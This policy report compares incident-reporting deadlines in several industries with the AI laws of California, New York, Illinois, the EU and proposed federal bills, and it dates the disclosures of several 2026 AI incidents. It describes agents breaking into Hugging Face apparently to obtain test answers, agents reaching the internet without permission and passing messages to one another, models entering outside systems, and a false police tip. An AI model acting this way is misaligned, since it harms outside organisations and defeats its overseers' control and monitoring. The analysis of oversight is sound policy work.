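| Serious, unexpected drug reactions (US) | Receipt of a report | 15 days | 90% |
| Device malfunctions, injuries and deaths (US) | Awareness of the event | 30 days | 71%, or 84% of reports with valid dates |
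| Severe crashes with automated driving (US) | Notice of an alleged crash | 5 days | No published figure |
| Material cyber incidents (US) | The company's own finding of materiality | 4 business days | No published figure |
| Breaches of personal data (EU) | Awareness of the breach | 72 hours | No EU-wide figure |
| Exploited software flaws (EU) | Awareness of exploitation | 24 hours for the first warning | Too new to measure |

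Ranking these industries by punctuality would be a mistake, because a rule that starts the deadline late makes firms look prompt by excluding the slow part of their response. NHTSA's trigger is harder on companies, so one that reports honestly under it might look worse than one that took longer to find an incident material.

### A waiver for pilots who report within ten days

Most of these rules rely on penalties for lateness, which give a firm that has missed the deadline a reason to stay silent. A US aviation scheme rewards early reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report a mistake or hazard to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

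Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs through the assigned altitude. The scheme works as follows:

1. The pilot sends NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot became aware or should have become aware of it.
2. NASA returns a dated receipt, then removes names and other identifying details before adding the report to its database.
3. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still investigate and find that the pilot broke the rules.
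4. The pilot produces the receipt, and the FAA waives the fine or licence suspension.

The safe harbour does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that show the pilot is unfit to fly. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. Airlines and regulators can study the anonymous reports, but the FAA cannot use them to identify and punish the people who wrote them.

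Pilots have the strongest incentive to report a mistake when someone else may have noticed it. A pilot who is sure that nobody saw the mistake is unlikely to need the waiver's protection, so the waiver should bring in more reports of errors that radar or a controller could have caught. Anonymity may persuade pilots to report unnoticed errors too, since doing so carries little risk.

NASA has received more than two million reports, so people are willing to use the scheme. But nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported, so there is no equivalent of the 90% figure for drugs. It is also unclear how much the waiver contributes, because some pilots would report even without it, out of concern for safety. The scheme is stronger evidence that a separate recipient and a short safe harbour can produce many reports than that most incidents are reported.

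The aviation reporting scheme may not transfer easily to firms. A pilot could lose their licence and income, while a large company might treat a modest fine as a cost of doing business. NASA can also hide a pilot's identity among many thousands of others, but an unusual failure in a well-known product may identify its maker even after officials remove the name.

### Software flaws that become public on a fixed date

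Software security relies on the threat of publication instead of fines. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker and sets a date for publishing the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that passes such reports to software makers, normally publishes a flaw 45 days after first reporting it, whether or not the company has fixed it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a 90-day limit.

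The company has little control over this deadline. An outsider knows when the message went out, so the company cannot supply a later trigger date. It also cannot prevent disclosure by deciding that the flaw is not material or by staying silent. It can still influence whether customers have a fix by the time attackers read about the flaw.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) found that publishing a flaw made a company that had not yet released a fix nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, a company with a 1% chance of releasing a fix each day would have a 26% chance of releasing it within 30 days. If the daily chance were 2.5%, the 30-day chance would be 53%.

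That estimate mainly concerns what companies do after a flaw becomes public, whereas a fixed disclosure date is meant to make them act before then. Arora and colleagues also found that companies responded more slowly to flaws that had not come through CERT, which fits the idea that CERT's deadline matters. But they offered other explanations. CERT may handle more important flaws, and its analysis and contacts with software companies may help those companies work faster.

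According to Project Zero's own figures, companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier, and only one flaw missed the deadline that year (Schoen, 2022, *A walk through Project Zero metrics*). There was no comparison group without a deadline, and companies may have become better at fixing flaws for other reasons. They may also give Google's reports more attention than those of an unknown researcher.

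Publishing a flaw on a fixed date can harm the people it is meant to protect. If the company hasn't released a fix by then, attackers learn about a flaw that customers can't yet repair. A shorter deadline puts more pressure on the company but makes this more likely, especially for devices that are slow to update. Regulators who require private notice of a flaw avoid that risk but lose the pressure that comes from publication.

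### Events that never become late reports

A punctuality rate covers only events that a firm eventually reports. The 15-day deadline for reporting drug reactions also starts only when the company hears of a reaction, which may be months after the patient fell ill. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the whole delay, from the start of a reaction to the FDA report. The median was 327.5 days for reactions to the antibiotic telithromycin that were not yet known, and it fell to 16 days after the FDA issued an advisory about them. For varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, the median fell from 173 days to 57.

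The legal deadline had not changed, so the delay probably fell because doctors and patients recognised the reaction sooner once they knew to look for it. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because the slowest reports of recent reactions might not have arrived when the researchers collected their data. Even so, the delay before a company hears of a reaction can be many times longer than the 15 days it then has to report it.

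Many reactions are never reported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies in 12 countries in which the median rate of under-reporting was 94%. If that rate and the 10% late rate both applied to 1,000 reactions, 940 would go unreported, six would be reported late and 54 would be reported on time. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different countries and kinds of reaction, but it shows how little more regulators might learn if reports were more punctual.

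Surveys of health workers suggest a similar problem with medical devices. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* found that about 45% of health workers had come across a harmful event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The results varied widely between surveys. In the United States, individual clinicians have no legal duty to report such events, so the manufacturer's 30-day reporting period may never begin.

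Firms can also fail to report harm they know about, and these missing reports don't lower their punctuality rates. Three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines over four drugs, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions, according to *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions*.

Regulators can find some missing reports by checking other sources. NHTSA compares crash reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints. In a letter to Tesla, it asked why the company had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency knew about from a newspaper. Tesla may have had a valid reason, since the reporting order applies only if the automated system was in use shortly before the crash. But NHTSA could ask only because the crash happened on a public road, where outsiders could see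 it.

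## The deadlines that AI laws set

An AI model that evades its developer's monitoring may leave evidence only on the developer's computers, so officials will often learn of the event only if a law requires the developer to report it. As of December 2026, California and the European Union have reporting laws in force. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and Congress has not passed one.

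### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording. Each sets separate deadlines for public reports on new models, incident reports, and summaries of the risks of internal use.

Frontier developers must publish the report before or when they deploy a model. All of them must state basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. "Large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information is enough. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but the California Legislature requires them to describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full information for five years.

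Developers must report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require it to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but they don't have to, so a hurried first report may be the only one that officials receive.

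In Illinois, incident reports go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. In New York, they go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services under an amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) that the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Like California, both states exempt the reports from public-records requests and plan anonymised yearly summaries instead. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

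Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state, but in New York and Illinois, officials must approve it.

New York and Illinois cap the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, they set no daily penalty for a late incident report. They do charge a large developer $1,000 for each day it operates without a current disclosure statement, which lists its names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The developer must file this statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in either state, but the statement does not cover what the model can do.

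Illinois is introducing its law in stages, and many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Those duties include publishing a safety framework, which explains how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and hiring an independent auditor every year. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The law sets no later starting date for incident reports or transparency reports, so these duties appear to begin in January 2027. For the first year, transparency reports would then have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This may not matter much in practice, since California already requires large developers to have a framework.

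### European deadlines that depend on the harm

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers must report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

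The Act gives no number of days for these reports, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does. Signing the Code is voluntary, though a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The time allowed for a first report runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
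- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves);
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Developers have more time to report a death than the theft of a model, perhaps because it takes longer to establish that a model contributed to a death. They must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The state laws require only the first report.

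The Code also requires a safety report on each model by the time the developer places it on the EU market. The AI Office may accept the full report up to 15 business days later if the developer is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version. A developer that launched a model on Monday 1 March 2027 could deliver the full report as late as 22 March. The public receives a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

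European officials should at least know that a model exists before its release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. This notice can arrive during training, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far above the states' caps.

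### The White House demand and two federal bills

In October 2026, the White House's new AI policy task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report security incidents and repair the damage. This followed Anthropic's disclosure that a test model had submitted visa applications to the State Department. The task force called reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. It wanted immediate notice and said it would not tolerate late reports, but named no penalty for them, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

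Without a defined trigger or a fixed window, a company can't be sure when its report is late, and officials would struggle to prove that it is. The task force may yet propose a firmer deadline. President Trump established it on 4 October and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, and it is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations are due by 1 February 2027.

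By November the task force had asked federal agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, to encourage companies to report more of them, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. This resembles the waiver for pilots who report their own mistakes, but pilots know the terms of their waiver before they report. A company can rely much less on a request to agencies.

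Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days, and to send further reports as they learned more. The Secretary would decide which models the duty covers. The House referred the bill to a committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

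Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan followed with a broader bill in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require incident reports to the Commerce Department within 72 hours and a public report on each new model before or at deployment. An earlier draft allowed 15 days for incident reports, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

Both bills would increase the penalty the longer a report is delayed. The penalty for a report 30 days late could reach $60 million under Moran's bill and $30 million under the FRONTIER Act, compared with $1 million in California.

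As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new incident-reporting duties. In November Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a revised bill that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The administration has also tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, so the state deadlines still stand.

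| Rule | Trigger | Window | Recipient | Does the public see the report? | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model report: California, New York, Illinois | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Before or at the same moment | Public | Yes, with redactions | $1 million; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | January 2026 in California, January 2027 elsewhere |
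| Internal-use summary: same states | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months or another schedule | State agency | No | As above | As above |
| Incident report: California | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No, only a yearly summary | $1 million | January 2026 |
| Incident report: New York | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No, only a yearly summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
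| Incident report: Illinois | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | No, only a yearly summary by 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Incident report: EU | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | No | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Model report: EU | Placing the model on the market | By that date, or 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | A summary, if necessary | As above | As above |
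| White House demand | Any security incident | Immediate | Government and those affected | Not specified | None named | October 2026, but not a law |
| Moran's bill | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce | No | $2 million a day | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act (incidents) | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Commerce Department | No, only a yearly summary | $1 million a day | Not passed |

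The three states and the FRONTIER Act also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Moran's bill would have the Secretary set a shorter deadline for such danger.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

A 72-hour window makes no difference if an event falls outside the legal definition. California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
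2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. If a model acting alone launched a cyberattack that caused $400 million in damage and injured nobody, the developer could probably argue that the attack was not reportable.

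The injury requirement excludes some events that officials would presumably want to know about. If thieves copied the weights of a leading model and nobody had yet been harmed, the developer would not have to report the theft in any of the three states. It would have to report it within five days under the European Code if the breach was serious, within 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act, and within seven days under Moran's bill, which also covers attempted thefts that had a credible chance of success. A report made only after the stolen model had injured someone would come too late to help the police recover it or to warn likely victims.

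Only the fourth category requires no harm. In the earlier invented example, a model falsified log entries and got round its developer's monitoring. The developer had to report this only if the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge this. Two companies could see the same log entries and honestly reach different conclusions.

Moran's bill would go furthest beyond actual harm, covering near misses in which serious harm was likely and only luck prevented it. For example, a model might give someone workable instructions for making a weapon, but the person lacks the skill to follow them. The near-miss rule would not apply if the developer's own safeguards had stopped the attempt.

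### Deployment, tests and internal use

A developer must publish the report only when it deploys a model by making it available to third parties. Giving third parties a model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Illinois adds research to that exception.

These definitions leave some doubt about whether early access counts as deployment. Suppose a developer gives 50 companies a new model two months before its general release. If the companies' main task is to look for faults, no report is due yet. If they use the model to serve their own customers, the developer has probably deployed it. A developer that wanted to postpone its report could describe the programme as an evaluation, and a regulator would have to establish the programme's primary purpose.

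Updates raise a similar problem, because a new report is due only if the developer has "substantially modified" the model. The state laws don't define this phrase. They require a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough, so the developer partly decides when a new report is due. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set the criteria. That bill would also let a developer postpone the public report on a confidential deployment for security reasons, as long as the department received the report by the time the deployment began.

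Internal use never triggers the public report, but developers must report incidents that occur during it, and all three states ask them to specify whether an incident did. Apart from these incident reports, officials depend on the quarterly summaries. If a developer assessed a model on 5 January and immediately gave it to its engineers, the state might not receive the summary until the end of March. The AI Act has a similar limit. Its recitals, which guide how courts read it, indicate that a developer has not placed a model on the market if it uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

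#### The exception for tests

The fourth category of critical safety incident excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to produce it. Without this exception, a developer that tested thoroughly for deception might have to file many incident reports that it could have avoided by not testing. The exception removes that reason to avoid testing, but it covers only tests for deception. If a model deceived its developer during an ordinary test of its programming skills, the developer could not easily rely on the exception.

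Moran's bill has a narrower exception, which applies only if the test was the sole reason for the behaviour, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in production. A developer that found deception while testing a model already on sale would have to report it. Officials would learn more about models in public use, but developers would have less reason to keep testing them.

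The same bill would require developers to report some test results in their own right. If a developer learned in March that an unreleased model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, it would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce, even if it didn't plan to release the model until June. The government would then know about the danger before the developer decided to release the model, which no state incident rule guarantees.

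As Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts, a duty to report such findings could discourage developers from looking for them. Moran's bill reduces that risk by barring governments from using a report to regulate or punish the developer, except for breaking the reporting rule itself. Agencies could still use the report to prevent a danger to the public, and courts could still hold the developer liable using evidence obtained independently. This protection would not help much if the developer mainly feared that the government would stop a profitable release.

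### When a developer counts as knowing

California's law does not define "discovering" an incident, and none of the three state laws specifies whose knowledge counts. An automated monitor might flag suspicious behaviour on Friday evening, an engineer might read the alert on Monday, and the safety team might understand it on Wednesday. If a 72-hour deadline ran from the Friday alert, the report would be due on Monday evening, before the safety team had understood the alert. The US order on automated driving avoids much of this ambiguity by counting information from any source.

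The phrase "reasonable belief" in the New York and Illinois laws helps, because a developer can't wait for certainty before reporting. But these laws, like California's, don't require the report to include the date from which the deadline runs. Moran's bill would require the date or approximate period of discovery.

The European trigger gives developers more time when the cause of an event is unclear. If a developer heard of a power failure on Monday and learned on Friday that its model had been involved, the two days under the Code would run from Friday.

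Officials in the three states can receive reports of incidents from the public as well as from developers. California and Illinois also protect employees who manage these risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public safety. An employee can do this before any incident has happened, when the developer has nothing to report.

### Reports published at the moment of release

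A developer complies with all three state laws even if it posts its report at the moment it opens a model to customers. The first customers can therefore choose the model before anyone has had time to read a long technical document, let alone check it. The original JOBS Act gave investors in new share offerings more time by requiring 21 days between publication and the road show.

Concurrent publication may still deter a developer from releasing a dangerous model. Most customers choose a model in the weeks and months after its launch, so a developer could lose almost as much business from an alarming report published on launch day as from one published a month earlier. In the model of the candidate and the donation, d, the share of the loss that remains when the audience learns late, would then be close to 1.

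The greater drawback is the lack of scrutiny before release. Outside researchers can't test the developer's claims in time to change its decision, and a regulator that reads the report on launch day has no waiting period in which to object. How much this matters depends on whether the developer can reverse the release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it if readers find a serious problem, but a developer that has let anyone download the weights can't recall the copies.

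Two reasonable arguments support letting developers publish their reports at launch. An earlier report would reveal product plans to competitors, and it could describe a version that customers never receive, because developers may still be changing a model shortly before its release. Both arguments are weaker for a confidential report to a regulator. Yet the European Code, which relies on such reports, lets developers submit the full version after launch.

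Under the state laws, the public can also learn of a change in safety policy after the release it affects. Large developers must follow their published frameworks, but they may change them and have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer could relax a testing requirement on 1 June, release on 10 June a model that would have failed the old test, and publish the new framework on 1 July. The report published with the model would have to summarise the tests the developer ran, so a careful reader might notice that one was missing, but the justification could come three weeks later.

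## How AI developers have timed their disclosures

The evidence on AI developers consists of the dates on their safety reports and the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published of several incidents in 2026. It shows what developers did but cannot show whether legal deadlines caused it, because no comparable group of developers was exempt from the new laws and the models became much more capable while the laws were coming into force.

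### Reports that came after launch in 2025

Before 2026, no US law required developers to publish a system card, which is a report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, OpenAI, Google and xAI voluntarily committed to be open about how they handle serious risks. In 2025, each of them released a powerful system weeks before publishing its system card.

| Release | Available from | Report published | Delay |
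|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

OpenAI first offered Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, only to people on its most expensive subscription. It published the system card on the day it extended the product to cheaper plans, and said in the card that it had tested Deep Research for safety before the first launch. Google described its March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, and said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish a report when the model became generally available. The report it published in April was only a few pages long, and outside experts complained that they could not judge the testing from it. xAI does not seem to have given a public reason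 for its delay, but one of its advisers, Dan Hendrycks, told critics that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

For several weeks, customers had only the companies' word that the tests had taken place. The time needed to write a long report may explain part of the delay, but not why a company that had finished its tests could not publish a short summary at launch.

All three releases would probably have broken California's current rule, which requires a report no later than deployment. Google would have struggled to sustain an argument that an experimental release was a form of evaluation, which the rule exempts, because it had offered the model to paying subscribers.

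### Reports since California's law took effect

No published survey seems to have compared release dates with report dates since California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. OpenAI's releases are the best documented, because a critic, the non-profit AI watchdog The Midas Project, has examined them for violations. In September 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year.

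The allegations concern what OpenAI published, not when. The law holds large developers to their own safety frameworks, and OpenAI published its framework in May. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework committed OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI would then give the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier would determine which precautions the company took.

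OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. All three had system cards, but none included the promised tiers. OpenAI had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework. Under that policy it gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk, "critical", so it did disclose at least one alarming result. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy has no category for loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had made most prominent.

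OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices match particular legal requirements. On that view, an assessment under the older policy might satisfy the newer one. This defence is reasonable where the categories overlap, as they do for cyberattacks, but weaker for loss of control.

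The dispute also depends on whether OpenAI assigned the tiers, which outsiders don't know. If it never did, it seems to have departed from its own framework. If it did but kept them private, a court would have to decide whether they were among the results the law requires developers to summarise. Three violations could lead to a fine of up to $3 million.

OpenAI's record is consistent with the idea that developers now publish reports on time but leave out parts they promised. A watchdog looking for violations would have had good reason to mention a late system card, and the reported allegations do not include one. This is only indirect evidence of punctuality, and it covers one company. Incomplete reports are also not new, as complaints about Google's 2025 report show.

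Still, an omission is harder to detect than a late report, which a journalist can identify by comparing two dates. The Midas Project had to compare each system card with a separate policy document to find the missing tiers. It could do so only because OpenAI had made a specific promise, and a vaguer framework would have given critics less to check.

### How long it took incidents to come out

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their models acted on outside systems without permission. The cases in the table happened during testing or similar automated work, not while customers were using the models.

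| Case | Occurrence | Detection by the developer | Notice to those affected | Publication | Longest known gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 19 July | By 21 July | 21 July | Occurrence to detection: up to 10 days |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Occurrence to detection: about three months |
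| An Anthropic model enters another organisation's system | January | August | Date not published | September | Occurrence to detection: about seven months |
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Occurrence to detection: 72 days |

In all four cases, the developer took longer to detect the incident than to report it to anyone. Among the three cases with exact dates, the longest gap between detection and report was nine days, for the police tip.

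#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents' activity, and the next day staff connected it with the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

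KQED reported that Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI's prompt disclosure was less voluntary than it might appear, because Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July and was already investigating in public. OpenAI's role could have come out anyway, and admitting it early was probably better for the company than waiting.

The date of detection is also debatable. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity had disrupted an internal service, but the leaders handling it did not understand the significance of the messages. Staff repaired the service and resumed the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

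If detection means the first time an employee saw the unauthorised behaviour, OpenAI took about eight weeks to recognise and disclose the problem, not two days. The attack had not yet happened in May, so no deadline for reporting it could have started then. But the earlier behaviour was a warning, and people at OpenAI saw it before the harm occurred.

OpenAI (2026) did not mention the May observations in its first announcement, which credited the company's security team with discovering the activity. The company may not yet have connected those observations with the attack. On 28 July it added that the models had also used four accounts on other services during the incident, and that it would continue notifying the services' owners. Some owners may therefore have heard later than Hugging Face did. Hugging Face released its own 23-page report (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its full technical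 report on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement, and the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research published theirs the same day.

#### Anthropic's search after OpenAI's announcement

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. The company examined 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. An error in the test set-up had left the models connected to the internet.

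Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations the following Monday but reached only two at first. Neither had noticed the intrusions, and they might never have learned of them without Anthropic's search.

This is unusually direct evidence of one disclosure leading to another. Anthropic itself named the cause, and the search began almost immediately. OpenAI's announcement came too late to protect Hugging Face but still changed what another developer did. No US deadline had forced the announcement, however, so it shows the value of the information rather than the effect of a legal duty.

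US Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates support his criticism, because records of the earliest incident had existed since April and Anthropic found it within a day or so of starting to look. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test records after the fact.

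But Anthropic's three-month gap is known only because the company looked. Similarly, the device maker BD attributed late reports to a search of its old service records.

#### What a quick disclosure missed

Anthropic's first search, which was AI-assisted to get through the records quickly, missed a batch of test runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the batch in August while collecting records for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of a Claude model entered another organisation's system. The model also read personal information about one individual, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

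Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine more closely, and the company found no further incidents of similar severity. It published the January case in September.

In the same publication, Anthropic withdrew part of its July explanation. It had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. The company said its wish to disclose the incidents promptly had limited the earlier analysis.

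The July report was still useful, because the affected organisations needed to know about the intrusions before anyone had established why the models behaved as they did. Its weakness was in the explanation rather than the basic facts, and readers who saw only the first version would have formed too favourable a view of the models.

On 10 August, Casar asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic replied on 24 August, and on 2 September Casar complained that the reply had not fully answered the question. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August but has not given the exact day, so the dates do not show whether it already knew of that incident when it replied.

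#### The police tip

On 18 July a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police while generating and performing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic told the police on 7 October that it had discovered the false tip on 28 September, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic published an account on 9 October.

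The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened, so reporting it faster after detection could have saved at most nine of the 81 days. The delay did little damage because the police website had marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. If detectives had taken it seriously, they could have spent almost 12 weeks following a false lead before Anthropic warned them.

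The notice would have met a 15-day deadline running from discovery, such as California's, but would have missed a 72-hour deadline by six days. Anthropic notified the three organisations in July, on the third day after it identified the incidents, so whether those notices would have met a 72-hour deadline depends on the exact times. Neither deadline would have reduced the time the incidents went unnoticed.

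#### Incidents with missing dates

Other cases have gaps in the public record. Anthropic's case, which prompted the White House's demand for incident reports, involved 20 incomplete visa applications that a model filed in May and August. The company disclosed them in October. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself. About five months passed between the first applications and publication, but without a public detection date, it is impossible to tell how long Anthropic took to notice the applications and how long it then took to disclose them.

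OpenAI apologised in September after one of its agents hacked an Australian health data portal, according to CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website*. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. If the two accounts describe the same events, OpenAI apologised about three months after the intrusion.

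A developer has less control over the timing of disclosure when an outside tester holds the records, because the tester can publish first. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In that test, unlike Anthropic's, the evaluators had deliberately given the model internet access.

The dated cases are probably a small part of the total. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of these incidents may have been minor, and they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Still, the delays in the published cases can't be taken as typical of incidents that developers did not publish or never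 found.

### Whether the law required these reports

California's incident-reporting law had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators instead.

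The legal answer may be less certain than the official's statement suggests. The research organisation LawAI considers it "far from clear" whether the state laws required a report. Nobody seems to have been physically injured, so the only reporting category that could apply is the one for deception that materially increases catastrophic risk, which does not require harm to have occurred.

The attack arguably fits this last category, because the agents bypassed restrictions and communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised. The exception for tests designed to produce deception would not obviously apply, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. But bypassing a control does not necessarily mean deceiving the developer, and a court might also find that the risk of a catastrophe had not increased enough. The official spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators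 published their full reports, so the state's view may have rested on less evidence than is now available.

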